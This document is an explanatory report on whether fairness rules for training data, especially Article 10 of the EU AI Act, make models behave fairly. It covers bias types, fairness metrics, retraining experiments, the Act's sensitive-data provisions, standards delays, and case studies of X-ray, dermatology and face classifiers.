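# Do fairness rules for training data make AI models behave fairly?

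## Dataset duties, model outputs and how each is measured

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether automated systems treat groups of people differently without good reason, and of how to prevent this. Most current AI systems are machine-learning models, whose behaviour comes largely from statistical patterns in a large collection of examples called the training data. Banks, employers and hospitals use such models to score borrowers, rank applicants and decide which patients need attention first. Large language models, which write text, and image models, which label or generate pictures, are also machine-learning models. An output disparity is a measurable difference between groups in a model's predictions, texts or mistakes.

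Some lawmakers and standards bodies regulate training data because the data shape the model. A dataset duty is a requirement, in a law or a standard, on what training data contain or on how a developer examines and corrects them, with the aim of fairness. The best-known example is Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires developers of high-risk systems (those for listed sensitive fields such as hiring, or for the safety of regulated products) to use representative data and look for bias in them. The terms used in standards presuppose a link between data and behaviour. *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2021 technical report from ISO, the international standards body, that defines data bias as properties of data that, if not addressed, make an AI system work better for some groups than for others. Only measuring the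 model can show whether a particular skew in a particular dataset has that effect.

### From the rule to the decision

A dataset duty affects people indirectly. The rule changes the data, the data change the model, and the model changes decisions. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, describe two similar hypothetical cases in which collecting more data helps only once. An engineer finds that her smile detector misses more women's smiles than men's. She adds pictures of women until she has equal numbers of each, and the detector improves for women. Her colleague has a model that rarely rates women as suitable job candidates. He also collects more records of women, but the results don't change. His model learned from human assessors' scores, which were used as a proxy for the candidates' real qualifications, so adding more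 of the same scores didn't change what it learned.

Suresh and Guttag also describe the difference using functions. One function, s, samples people from the population, and another, t, turns each person's true quality into a recorded answer. Training on the result produces a model, f, and a final function, h, turns the model's output into a decision. Collecting data on more women changes s, but the hiring model's fault is in t, which the new records also pass through.

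A rule constrains training data only weakly if it doesn't say what the data should match. Women ran 5% of Fortune 500 companies in 2018, so a set of chief executive photographs that matched those companies that year would show 95% men. One developer could defend that set as representative, and another could defend a set with equal numbers of men and women. The same problem arises with place and time, because data that fit Boston may not fit Indianapolis, or Boston thirty years later.

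Data that satisfy everyone can still produce an unequal model. HbA1c, a blood measure used to diagnose diabetes, differs in complex ways by ethnicity and sex, so a single model for all patients may suit no group well even if every group contributes the same number of records. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists another cause in the learning step, where compression, which shrinks a finished model to make it cheaper to run, lowers accuracy for minorities.

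People and institutions decide how to use a model's output. Courts have used criminal risk scores to help set the length of sentences, which the scores were not designed for. An operator may treat a model's rejection as final. Police may go to areas that a model flags, record more offences there, and so produce skewed records that are used to train the next model. Cleaner training data does not fix the first two problems, and the third can make later training data skewed again.

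### Stages of training and who controls the data

The party bound by a dataset duty often controls only part of the data, because a modern language model learns in stages. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents each stage for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across up to 5.9 trillion tokens of broad text. Two shorter stages follow, one on 100 billion tokens rich in mathematics, code and question-answering, and the other on long documents.

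Developers then fine-tune the pretrained model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen dataset. Instruction tuning is the kind of fine-tuning that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In Olmo 3's instruction tuning, the model first learns to imitate example answers, then trains on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally goes through reinforcement learning, in which it generates answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Another company may then fine-tune the assistant again on its own records, such as past loan applications. Training usually stops at deployment, when the system goes into use, and the user controls only the instructions and cases they enter.

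Under the AI Act, a "provider" develops a system or model and puts it on the market, and a "deployer" uses it. A general-purpose AI model, one that can do many different tasks, has its own provider. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, that provider must tell downstream companies the type and origin of its training data and how it curated them. A company that fine-tunes the model takes on a model provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training computation, and then it has to document only its own changes. So a firm that builds a hiring tool on another company's language model can examine all its own records but may know the pretraining text only from a description.

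Outside researchers often have less access, because many developers release a model's weights (the numbers set by training) but not its pretraining data. The developers of OLMo and of Apertus, another open model, publish their data as well as checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved after successive stages of training. *Represented but misread* (2026) includes both models because these releases let a researcher see at which stage a behaviour changed.

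### Kinds of skew in the data

Representation bias means that groups appear in the data in unequal or unrepresentative numbers. About 45% of the pictures in ImageNet, a widely used image collection, come from the United States and about 2% from India. Suresh and Guttag cite a finding that a classifier trained on ImageNet recognised bridegrooms less well in pictures from India and Pakistan. Sampling groups in exact proportion to the population does not solve the problem, because a group that makes up 5% of the population then makes up only 5% of the sample, and the model still has few examples of that group to learn from.

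Association bias concerns what appears alongside a group in the data. A text collection may contain "he" and "she" equally often, yet "she" may still appear near "nurse" far more often than near "engineer". Equal totals do not remove that pattern, because they do not make group and label statistically independent (Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues, 2024, *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*).

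Label bias occurs when the recorded answers a model learns from are skewed against a group. The standard example comes from American health systems, which used a commercial score to find patients with complex needs and enrol them in a programme. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* reports that the score predicted future medical spending rather than need. Because Black patients had less access to care, they cost less than equally sick white patients, so the programme enrolled them less often. This skew is hard to detect from the dataset alone. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* notes that the model predicted costs equally well for Black and white patients, so checking its accuracy against the recorded costs would have missed the problem.

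A proxy is a feature that reveals group membership even when nobody has recorded the group. First names and surnames are common examples. If a developer deletes the sex and ethnicity columns from a file of applicants, the names can still reveal most of that information.

### Two measures of fair decisions

Suppose a model gives each person a yes or a no. Write Ŷ = 1 for a yes, Y for the true answer (did the borrower in fact repay?) and S for the group. Demographic parity holds if the model says yes to each group at the same rate:

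P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 0)

Equalized odds holds if, among people with the same true answer, the rate of yes does not depend on group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, S = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, S = 0), for y = 0 and y = 1

Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, work through an invented bank that preselects mortgage applicants. It has 6,000 applicants with long careers, of whom 2,000 would repay on time, and 2,000 young applicants, of whom 200 would. Three possible classifiers give these results, with the long-career group first in each pair:

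| Classifier | Preselected | Repayers preselected | Defaulters preselected |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% / 30% | 30% / 30% | 30% / 30% |
| B | 43% / 34% | 70% / 70% | 30% / 30% |
| C | 30% / 30% | 70% / 70% | 10% / 26% |

Classifier B satisfies equalized odds but fails demographic parity, while Classifier C does the reverse. Classifier A satisfies both but is useless because it selects repayers and defaulters at the same rate.

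The arithmetic behind this is short. Let p be a group's base rate, the share who would repay, and let TPR and FPR be the shares of repayers and defaulters that the model preselects. The group's overall rate of yes is then p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR. If both groups have the same TPR and FPR, their rates of yes differ by

(p₀ − p₁) × (TPR − FPR)

For classifier B, the difference is (0.33 − 0.10) × (0.70 − 0.30), or about nine percentage points. It is zero only when the base rates are equal or the model cannot tell repayers from defaulters, as *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) also reports. For a perfect model, it would equal the full 23-point difference in base rates. *Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models* (2019) repeats this point from earlier work by Hardt and colleagues, along with their objection that a lender can meet demographic parity by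 accepting qualified people in one group and people at random in the other.

Equalized odds may therefore be the better target when the true answers it depends on are reliable. Whether a borrower repaid a loan is a fairly objective fact, but past hiring decisions are human judgements, and a model that reproduces biased decisions equally accurately for both groups satisfies equalized odds but keeps the bias. Demographic parity needs no true answers, which helps explain why it is used in practice. Bargh and colleagues find an equivalent measure in the framework that the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights uses to assess profiling. A developer who corrects data without saying which measure the correction is meant to improve may improve one and worsen the other.

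### Unequal decisions and stereotyped text

Neither measure fits a bedtime story or a generated picture, because there is no true answer to compare it with. Suresh and Guttag distinguish allocative harm, in which a group loses opportunities or resources, from representational harm, in which a system demeans or stereotypes a group. A search engine that shows advertisements about criminal records beside African American names causes representational harm even if nobody is denied a loan. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) adds quality-of-service harm, in which a system works less well for some people.

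Researchers usually measure stereotypes with short test sentences, for instance by checking whether a model links "he" to the physician more readily than "she". In *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) examined whether such tests predict behaviour in ordinary use. They ran three such tests on seven instruction-tuned models, then had the same models write bedtime stories, descriptions of imaginary product users and exercises for learners of English, and measured the link between gender and occupation in each task. Choosing a model by its short-test scores was no better than choosing at random for finding the one least biased in the writing tasks. Results from the three writing tasks also agreed little with one another. The sample was small, but the findings are reason enough not to assume that a stereotype score predicts anything else.

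A model's decisions need to be tested separately from its text. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) gave four language models invented profiles in hiring, lending and medical triage, identical except for a name that signalled race and gender. Across 7,909 decisions, they found a small effect in some of the hiring tests, at most about a third of the ordinary variation between repeated answers to the same prompt, with white male names scoring lowest. They had predicted that a model could write even-handed text and still make unequal decisions, but these models did not show that pattern. They also warn that, by chance alone, the gap between the highest and lowest of six groups averages 2.25 times the gap between two repeated runs. In an earlier draft, they had found a ratio of about 2.4 and interpreted it as substantial discrimination.

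### Correlation, intervention and comparison after fine-tuning

Claims that data cause an output disparity rest on three kinds of evidence. The easiest to obtain is a correlation. For example, a researcher counts how often male words appear near each of a hundred occupations in the training text, measures how often the trained model portrays each occupation as male, and fits a line to the two sets of numbers. R² is the share of the variation in the model's outputs that the line accounts for.

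A high R² shows that the model's skews follow the data's skews from one occupation to the next, but not what the model would do if somebody changed the data. R² is based on comparing different occupations, such as nurses and plumbers, in one text collection. Testing the effect of a dataset duty would require comparing the same occupation before and after correction, and there is no second model trained on corrected data to compare. Society's division of labour also shapes the names, life stories and job descriptions in the same text, as well as the example answers at later stages. All of these remain when a developer evens out the pronouns that the researcher counted. Even with a perfect R², balanced data could give a skewed model, for example if the model made every occupation 20 points more male than its data.

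Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, set out the problem for facts. A model that names Barack Obama's birthplace may only be choosing the city that appears most often beside his name, yet matching counts cannot prove it. The classic proof is to retrain on altered data, which is very expensive for large models. They instead estimated the effect by adjusting for confounders, the factors Z that influence both the count X and the prediction Y:

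P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, Z = z) × P(Z = z), summed over all values z

Here do(X) means setting the count by hand. Using this method, the researchers found that simple counts influenced predictions in the 32 models they studied. The estimate is only as good as the list of confounders, which they had to draw up themselves.

An intervention doesn't need that list. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) took early checkpoints of two OLMo 2 models and found professions for which the model did better on sentences with the stereotypical pronoun. They then swapped those pronouns for the opposite gender in every matching document of the next batch of training text. They retrained on both the altered batch and the original several times each, because even identical runs gave slightly different models. The gap between stereotypical and counter-stereotypical sentences shrank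 in both models, for male and female professions.

Their parallel experiment with facts shows that counting the documents in which two terms appear together can miss much of what a model learns from. Removing the documents that contained both halves of a fact ("Paris" and "France") made the models learn fewer of those facts, but accuracy stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above that of always guessing the most common answer. The learning disappeared only when they removed every document that mentioned either half, between 17% and 44% of the batch. Both experiments cover a short stretch of early pretraining, 500 steps for the smaller model and 150 for the larger, so they don't show how long the effect would last.

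Few researchers can repeat pretraining, so most test corrected data by fine-tuning. They train a pretrained model further on the corrected dataset and measure its bias. Görge and colleagues point out that several such studies then compare the result with the original pretrained model, which mixes the effect of the correction with that of further training, since further training on any text can shift a bias score. The proper comparison is with a second copy of the pretrained model, fine-tuned on the uncorrected dataset. Even that comparison tests only the correction of the fine-tuning data, which is the last and smallest body of data the model learns from, after trillions of uncorrected words.

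## The EU AI Act's rules on training data

Article 10 of the AI Act sets requirements for the datasets used in high-risk AI systems. It covers the training data a model learns from, the validation data developers use to tune it, and the testing data they use to check the finished system. The Act is the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024). The two institutions amended it through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI and dated 8 July 2026. The Official Journal published the amendment on 24 July, and it entered into force on 27 July.

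The amendment barely changed the data duties. In the European Commission's *Article 10*, a consolidated text as of 27 July 2026, only paragraphs 1, 5 and 6 differ from the original, and all three changes concern the use of sensitive personal data. The amendment moved the permission to use such data to a new Article 4a and broadened it. Its larger change was to the deadlines for providers to comply, which are now December 2027 or August 2028.

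### The four duties

Paragraph 2(f) requires providers to examine their datasets for possible biases that are likely to affect people's health and safety, harm their fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. It does not specify which groups to compare or which method to use. A provider who counts the men and women in a dataset has checked for representation bias but not for association bias, and the paragraph does not specify whether that check is enough.

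Two other items in the same list are relevant to label bias. They require providers to use suitable practices for annotation and labelling, and to state their assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent". The American health programme that used spending to stand for medical need relied on the assumption that spending reflected need. Under Article 10, its developer would have had to state that assumption, and somebody might then have questioned it.

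Paragraph 2(g) requires "appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate" the biases that the examination identified. A developer who examines the data superficially is therefore required to correct fewer biases. The only standard for the measures is that they be "appropriate". A developer could rebalance the dataset, delete passages or collect new records. Görge and colleagues built a text-cleaning pipeline with the Act in mind. The paragraph sets no limit on how much bias may remain in the data or the model afterwards.

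Paragraph 3 requires datasets to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors. They must also have appropriate statistical properties with regard to the people on whom the system will be used. This partly settles what the data should match, since it refers to those people rather than to society in general. However, a proportionate sample may contain too few records from small groups. "Appropriate statistical properties" could mean that the provider needs more, but the Act gives no figure. Providers can combine several datasets to meet the standard, so a small additional dataset could fill the gap.

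Freedom from errors does little against label bias, since the health programme's spending records were accurate as records of spending.

Under paragraph 4, datasets must take into account the particular geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which the system will be used, as far as its purpose requires. A provider who trains a diagnostic model on patients in one country and sells it in another has to consider how the two populations differ. So does a provider whose system learned from experienced professionals' questions but serves the general public.

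All four duties also apply to testing data. This matters for fairness because a provider can measure a disparity between groups only if the test set includes enough people from each. But Article 10 does not require the provider to measure it. It also does not specify whether to use demographic parity or equalized odds, or set a maximum gap between groups.

### Whether the duties extend to outputs

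Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, directly addresses biased outputs in high-risk systems that continue to learn after they go on the market. Providers must develop these systems to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the input for future operations. They must also address any such feedback loops with suitable measures.

A system that ranks benefit claims for fraud checks and keeps learning from the results could skew its own later data, as in the policing example. Article 15 requires the provider to interrupt that process, but it doesn't limit the disparity in the system's first rankings. The rule also seems not to cover a system with fixed weights, even if its maker later trains a new version on records the system helped to create. Article 10(2)(f) partly covers that case, because it requires providers to examine their data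 for bias, especially where outputs influence later inputs.

Legal scholars disagree about how far the Act's fairness rules go beyond the data. Kristof Meding's *It's complicated* (2025) compares the Act with EU non-discrimination law and technical measures of fairness. Meding concludes that the rules for high-risk systems cover both input data and output monitoring, but that they are partly inconsistent and that providers may be unable to carry out the necessary computations.

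On a narrow reading, Article 10 governs only the dataset. It imposes conditions on "data sets" and lists the search for bias as a data-management practice, alongside collection, labelling and cleaning. Other articles cover the system's performance, and some of their requirements would be superfluous if Article 10 already governed outputs. Article 9 requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and thresholds defined in advance. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to describe, where appropriate, how the system performs for particular groups. The technical documentation must include the metrics used to measure potentially discriminatory impacts.

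The wider reading starts from the harms that Article 10 names. Data leads to discrimination only when a system uses it to make or inform a decision, so a provider cannot judge whether a skew is "likely" to lead to discrimination without finding out what the model does with it. The legislators' 2026 explanation gives this reading some support, because it lists bias, alongside unpredictable model behaviour, among the risks "inherent to AI systems" that the requirements for high-risk systems address. The draft technical standard on bias also covers bias from algorithmic factors such as design choices, as well as bias in any data used to build or assess a system, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the entry for the draft by the German standards body DIN.

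The difference between the narrow and wider readings matters when a correction fails. In Suresh and Guttag's example, a developer added records of women, but this did not help because the assessors' scores were skewed. On the narrow reading, he has made his data more representative and may have done enough, provided that he also examined the scores. On the wider reading, a measure that leaves the model just as skewed was not "appropriate", so he has to try another, such as replacing the scores with a better record of job performance.

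The wording of Article 10 better supports the narrow reading, although its purpose better supports the wider one. Article 10 sets no numerical standard for outputs under either reading. Even under Article 9, the provider chooses the metrics and thresholds, which only have to suit the system's purpose.

### Using sensitive data to find bias

To check whether a system treats ethnic groups differently, a provider usually needs to know each person's ethnicity. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, generally prohibits processing data on ethnicity and other "special categories" of personal data. An annotated edition of *Article 4a* lists these categories: racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade-union membership, genetic and biometric data, health, and sex life or sexual orientation. Sex and age are not on the list,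 so a provider can compare men with women, or young applicants with old ones, under ordinary privacy rules, but needs a special legal basis to compare ethnic groups.

Article 4a(1) supplies that basis to providers of high-risk systems. They may use sensitive data only exceptionally, as far as is strictly necessary for the detection and correction of bias under Article 10, and only if they meet six conditions:

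- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
- Technical limits prevent re-use of the data, and the provider applies state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation (replacing names and other identifiers with codes).
- The provider controls and documents access, so that only authorised people bound by confidentiality can see the data.
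- No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
- The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
- The provider's records explain why it needed sensitive data and why other data would not have sufficed.

These safeguards protect the people in the dataset, but some of them make repeated measurement harder. A company cannot simply give the ethnicity records to the firm that supplied its language model to look for the cause of a disparity. Once the company has corrected the disparity, it has to delete the records. A later update to the model could bring the disparity back, and the company would then need to justify and assemble a new set.

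In *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*, Davenport (2025) explained why the European committee on AI standards was not writing a standard for this provision, then Article 10(5). Davenport, who convenes the working group responsible for data and bias, called the provision "a conditional permission, not a requirement". The committee also had no earlier work to draw on and did not know how to standardise phrases such as "strictly necessary". The 2026 amendment kept those phrases, so providers still have to interpret them for themselves.

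Article 4a(2) extends the permission to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. The European Parliament and Council justified this by saying that harmful bias can also come from a deployer's actions or from systems outside the high-risk category, such as some tools that score applications for public permits. A company that makes a general-purpose language model may now use ethnicity data to look for bias in it, under the same six conditions, but paragraph 2 states that it creates no obligation to do so. Providers of high-risk systems will still have to examine their data and act on what they find, because their duty comes from Article 10.

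The permission in Article 4a already applies. For systems such as hiring tools, it took effect more than sixteen months before the duty it supports, because the legislators wanted providers to be able to look for bias lawfully while they prepare for the high-risk rules.

### Models outside Article 10

Most uses of language and image models fall outside Article 10, because it binds only high-risk systems. A chatbot that writes bedtime stories or an image generator that draws doctors can repeat stereotypes from its training data without breaching the article. Even in the fields the Act lists as high-risk, a system does not count as high-risk if it meets certain conditions and poses no significant risk. The provider makes and documents that assessment, and national authorities can ask to see it.

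Article 53 sets out the main duties of providers of general-purpose models. Providers must write technical documentation for the EU's AI Office and national authorities, give information to companies that build the model into their own systems, and publish a summary of the content used for training. The documentation for the authorities must include, where applicable, the provider's methods for detecting unsuitable sources and identifiable biases. The list of information required for downstream companies is shorter and does not include the methods for detecting bias.

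Providers do not have to show in any of these documents that their data are representative. A provider could report that its text comes mainly from English-language websites and that it did not search for gender associations, and the report would be accurate and complete on that point. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, must also evaluate the models and reduce those risks, but Article 10's data criteria do not apply to them either. Providers of some openly released models do not have to prepare the documentation for authorities or downstream companies, unless the model poses systemic risk.

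### A recruitment tool built on another company's model

A hypothetical firm sells software that ranks job applications. It licenses a language model from a large AI company, fine-tunes it on 40,000 past applications from its customers, and sells the result to employers across the EU. The Act's list of high-risk systems includes those that filter applications or evaluate candidates, so the firm is the provider of a high-risk system. The employers are deployers, and the AI company is the provider of a general-purpose model.

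| Data | Who holds them | Which rules apply |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | The AI company | Article 53 documentation; application of Article 10 unclear |
| Example answers and preference ratings from instruction tuning | The AI company | Article 53 documentation; application of Article 10 unclear |
| 40,000 past applications | The recruitment firm | Article 10 in full |
| Applications set aside for testing | The recruitment firm | Article 10 in full |

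The firm can use its own records to count applicants by sex and age, check whether recruiters rejected similar candidates at different rates, and look for career gaps or first names that act as proxies. If most of the records come from German engineering companies, it has to consider whether they suit a Spanish hospital. To compare ethnic groups, it must first show that it meets the conditions of Article 4a.

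The model also has associations from text that the firm has never seen. It may connect nursing with women and engineering with men before it processes any applications. The firm cannot count anything in that text because it has only the AI company's description of it.

Whether the firm is responsible for the pretraining text depends on how one reads Article 10(1). High-risk systems that involve training must be "developed on the basis of" datasets that meet the quality criteria, "whenever such data sets are used". Pretraining is plainly a form of training, so on a strict reading the requirement covers the pretraining text, and the firm cannot show that it complies. On a looser reading, the requirement covers only the datasets that the firm itself used. The firm could then comply fully even if nobody had examined the largest body of data behind its product for bias. If the firm did no fine-tuning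 and only gave the model written instructions on how to rank people, it would have no training data of its own, and on the looser reading its Article 10 duties would cover only the test set.

Article 25(4) is meant to help in such situations. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of a model inside it to specify, in a written agreement, the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply fully. The 2026 regulation made breaches of this duty punishable by fines. Free and open-source components are exempt, unless they are general-purpose models. But the article does not expressly give the provider a right to inspect the pretraining text, and a small software company has little bargaining power over the agreement's terms. The supplier might offer test results or more access to the model instead of the text.

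A firm that starts from a finished chatbot instead of a model may be in a weaker position. Under Article 25(2), the maker of an ordinary AI system must help a company that turns it into a high-risk one by supplying documentation, disclosing known limitations and giving access for testing. The maker has no such duty if it has clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one.

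In practice, the firm can learn most about the hidden text from how its own tool behaves. It can test the tool's outputs by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in the name, or by comparing rankings for equally qualified men and women. Article 9's general testing duty gives the firm a reason to run these tests, and Article 10 requires its test data to suit the purpose, but the firm decides which disparity to measure and how much of it to accept.

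### Standards, dates and enforcement

Harmonised standards could make words like "sufficiently" and "appropriate" more precise. The European Commission requests these technical standards from the European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC. Once they have published a standard, the Commission checks it against the Act and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal. Providers who follow the standard then have a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities assume they meet the requirements it covers.

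The February 2026 *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (European Trade Union Confederation [ETUC], 2026) describes two draft standards that concern Article 10. The dataset standard, prEN 18284, defines metrics and methods for assessing representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness. The bias standard, prEN 18283, sets requirements for assessing and treating bias in both data and models. Experts reviewed the drafts in January and were still revising them in February. They aimed to send both drafts to the Commission by 15 June, before a public enquiry.

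In June 2025, Davenport presented an outline of the bias standard. It had one chapter on reducing bias in raw data and annotations and another on reducing the impact of that bias, which suggests that the drafters expected some bias to remain after cleaning. The part on measures of bias carried the note "help welcomed". That part could determine whether a provider should check for demographic parity, equalized odds or something else. Without it, two providers could follow the same procedure and aim for incompatible results.

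Progress since then has been slow. CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act* records that a working draft of the bias standard circulated in March 2026 for five weeks of comments, and that ETUC proposed more guidance on mitigation. DIN lists a draft dated November 2026. A draft does not give a presumption of conformity, and the bias standard may still be far from finished. The Act's quality-management standard is further along, yet it drew 1,288 comments in its public enquiry and failed to win enough support from national members. A later vote closed in June 2026, but CEN's catalogue entry, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), still lists the standard as not harmonised.

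To save time, the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC announced in *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) that a standard could skip its formal vote after a positive enquiry, with any comments left for the next version. This would bring a bias standard out sooner, but possibly with known faults. Confidentiality rules also cover the drafts while work continues, and on 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman called for more openness in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). Choosing a fairness measure means deciding who should bear a system's errors, which technical expertise alone cannot settle. *Standardised bias?* questions whether leaving such decisions to standards bodies is feasible or legitimate when fundamental rights are at stake.

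Legislators postponed the high-risk rules, originally due on 2 August 2026, partly because of the missing standards. They also cited delays in guidance and in setting up national authorities. Article 10 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the listed fields, including recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because they belong to regulated products such as medical devices. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendments were mostly cosmetic and gave Brussels more time. That description fits the data duties, since their content has not changed.

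Many high-risk systems will come under the rules even later, because a system already on the market when the rules start to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. The recruitment firm could launch its tool in November 2027 and keep selling the unchanged version without meeting Article 10.

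No provider has yet had to comply with Article 10, so there are no inspections, fines or court rulings under it, and nobody can compare systems before and after compliance. For now, evidence on whether such duties make outputs fairer has to come from experiments in which researchers changed the data.

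## Face, skin and patient classifiers

The case for representativeness rules is strongest for classifiers, models that sort pictures or records into a few fixed categories. A classifier trained on few examples from a group can fail that group in ways that are easy to count, such as missing tumours. It is also practical for researchers to retrain classifiers on changed data and measure the effect.

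### Sex balance in chest X-rays

Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020), in *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, varied the share of women in training sets of chest X-rays. They drew the sets from 112,120 images of 30,805 patients, labelled for 14 conditions such as pneumonia and hernia. The sets were equal in size and 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% female, with the same number of cases of each disease for men and women. The researchers tested each model on men and women separately and measured its AUC, the chance that it scores a random patient with the disease higher than a random patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

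Models trained only on X-rays of men did worse on women, and vice versa. When one sex made up only a quarter of the training images, average performance for that sex was significantly lower than with an even split. Models trained on an even split did about as well for each sex as models trained on that sex alone. The researchers found the same pattern with two other network designs and in a second collection of 224,316 X-rays. They attribute it to anatomical differences visible on X-rays, which make patterns learned from one sex fit the other less well. They urged the agencies that approve diagnostic software to recommend gender balance explicitly, which goes further than Article 10 of the AI Act.

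### Skin cancer on light and dark skin

In *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set*, Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022) found a larger gap and tried to close it. They collected 656 photographs of skin lesions from Stanford's clinics, each with a biopsy result, and called the set Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI). They graded patients on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from type I (lightest) to type VI (darkest). They then matched 207 images of the two darkest types with 208 of the two lightest by age, sex, date and whether the lesion was cancerous.

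All three existing cancer classifiers they tested did worse on dark skin. One of them, DeepDerm, caught 69% of the cancers on light skin and 23% of those on dark skin. The researchers had the weights of two models and fine-tuned both on 60% of DDI, keeping the rest for validation and testing. They repeated this with 20 random splits. The table gives AUC before and after fine-tuning.

| Model | Light skin, before | Dark skin, before | Light skin, after | Dark skin, after |
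|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepDerm | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| HAM 10000 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| ModelDerm | 0.64 | 0.55 | no access | no access |

Fine-tuning closed the gap and improved results for both groups. The researchers had also retrained DeepDerm on its original data with three methods designed to even out performance, but none reduced the gap. That suggests the model needed different images. *DDI-CoCo* (2024) replicated both the gap and its reduction.

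It is less clear that the problem with the old data was skin tone. Fine-tuning on DDI also exposed the models to images from Stanford's cameras and to the ambiguous lesions that doctors choose to biopsy. The researchers did not report fine-tuning a second copy only on light-skinned Stanford patients, which would have separated these effects. The diseases also differed by skin tone. Common types made up 42 of the 49 cancers on light skin but only 16 of the 48 on dark skin. When the researchers excluded rare diseases, ModelDerm's gap disappeared, but the other two models' gaps remained. *DDI-CoCo* reports that models also did better when a lesion contrasted strongly with the skin around it, and that fine-tuning narrowed the gap between high- and low-contrast images too.

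### Different diseases and different hospitals

Research from 2025 and 2026 emphasizes disease more than skin tone. In *Closing the AI generalisation gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences* (2025), Rikhye, Loh and colleagues tested a skin-disease model on two new sets of cases. Its errors were associated with certain categories of disease but not with patients' demographics. When the researchers resampled the new cases to match the mix of diseases in the model's development data, the differences in accuracy shrank. Among other remedies, they tried training on more examples of the rarer conditions.

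Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026), in *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*, tried to separate the two causes using public data. They trained a model on 35,346 images from Western collections of cancers and other growths, then froze it and tested a simple classifier that used its internal features. The classifier's balanced accuracy, which is its average accuracy across categories, was 0.62 on familiar growths but only 0.21 on a collection mostly of other conditions, such as eczema and infections. Random guessing among that collection's seven categories would score 0.14.

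On DDI, the same model's balanced accuracy differed by 0.14 between the skin-tone groups it classified best and worst. The gaps for three other models ranged from 0.10 to 0.18, with one model doing worst on the lightest skin and another on the darkest. But each group had only 55 to 77 test images, so the confidence interval for the first model's gap ran from 0.03 to 0.28, and Kunwor and colleagues call the skin-tone test underpowered. Their results are good evidence that the mix of diseases matters a great deal, but weak evidence that skin tone matters little. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, which pools 18 studies, reports that accuracy tended to be higher on lighter skin.

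A dataset can contain every skin tone in the right proportion and still lack the diseases that a clinic's patients have. Article 10's requirement that data suit the setting of use applies to this problem more directly than counting groups by skin tone does. The count also relies on the Fitzpatrick scale, which is disputed because it describes how skin reacts to ultraviolet light and was not designed to measure skin tone in general.

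Counting one characteristic at a time can also hide gaps in a dataset. For example, a dataset balanced by sex and by race separately could still include few Black women. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models*, a review of earlier research, reports that disparities in chest X-ray models can be larger for groups defined by more than one characteristic, such as Black women.

Yang and colleagues reported in 2024 that medical-imaging models corrected to be fair at one hospital often did not stay fair at others. A provider who corrects a model with one hospital's data therefore needs test results from the other hospitals that will use it.

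### Commercial face analysis after a public audit

Companies reduced large accuracy gaps in face analysis products already on sale. In their 2018 Gender Shades audit, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph and published each company's error rates. Microsoft's product was wrong for 20.8% of darker-skinned women (Corbett and Vanian, 2018, *Microsoft Improves Biased Facial Recognition Technology*).

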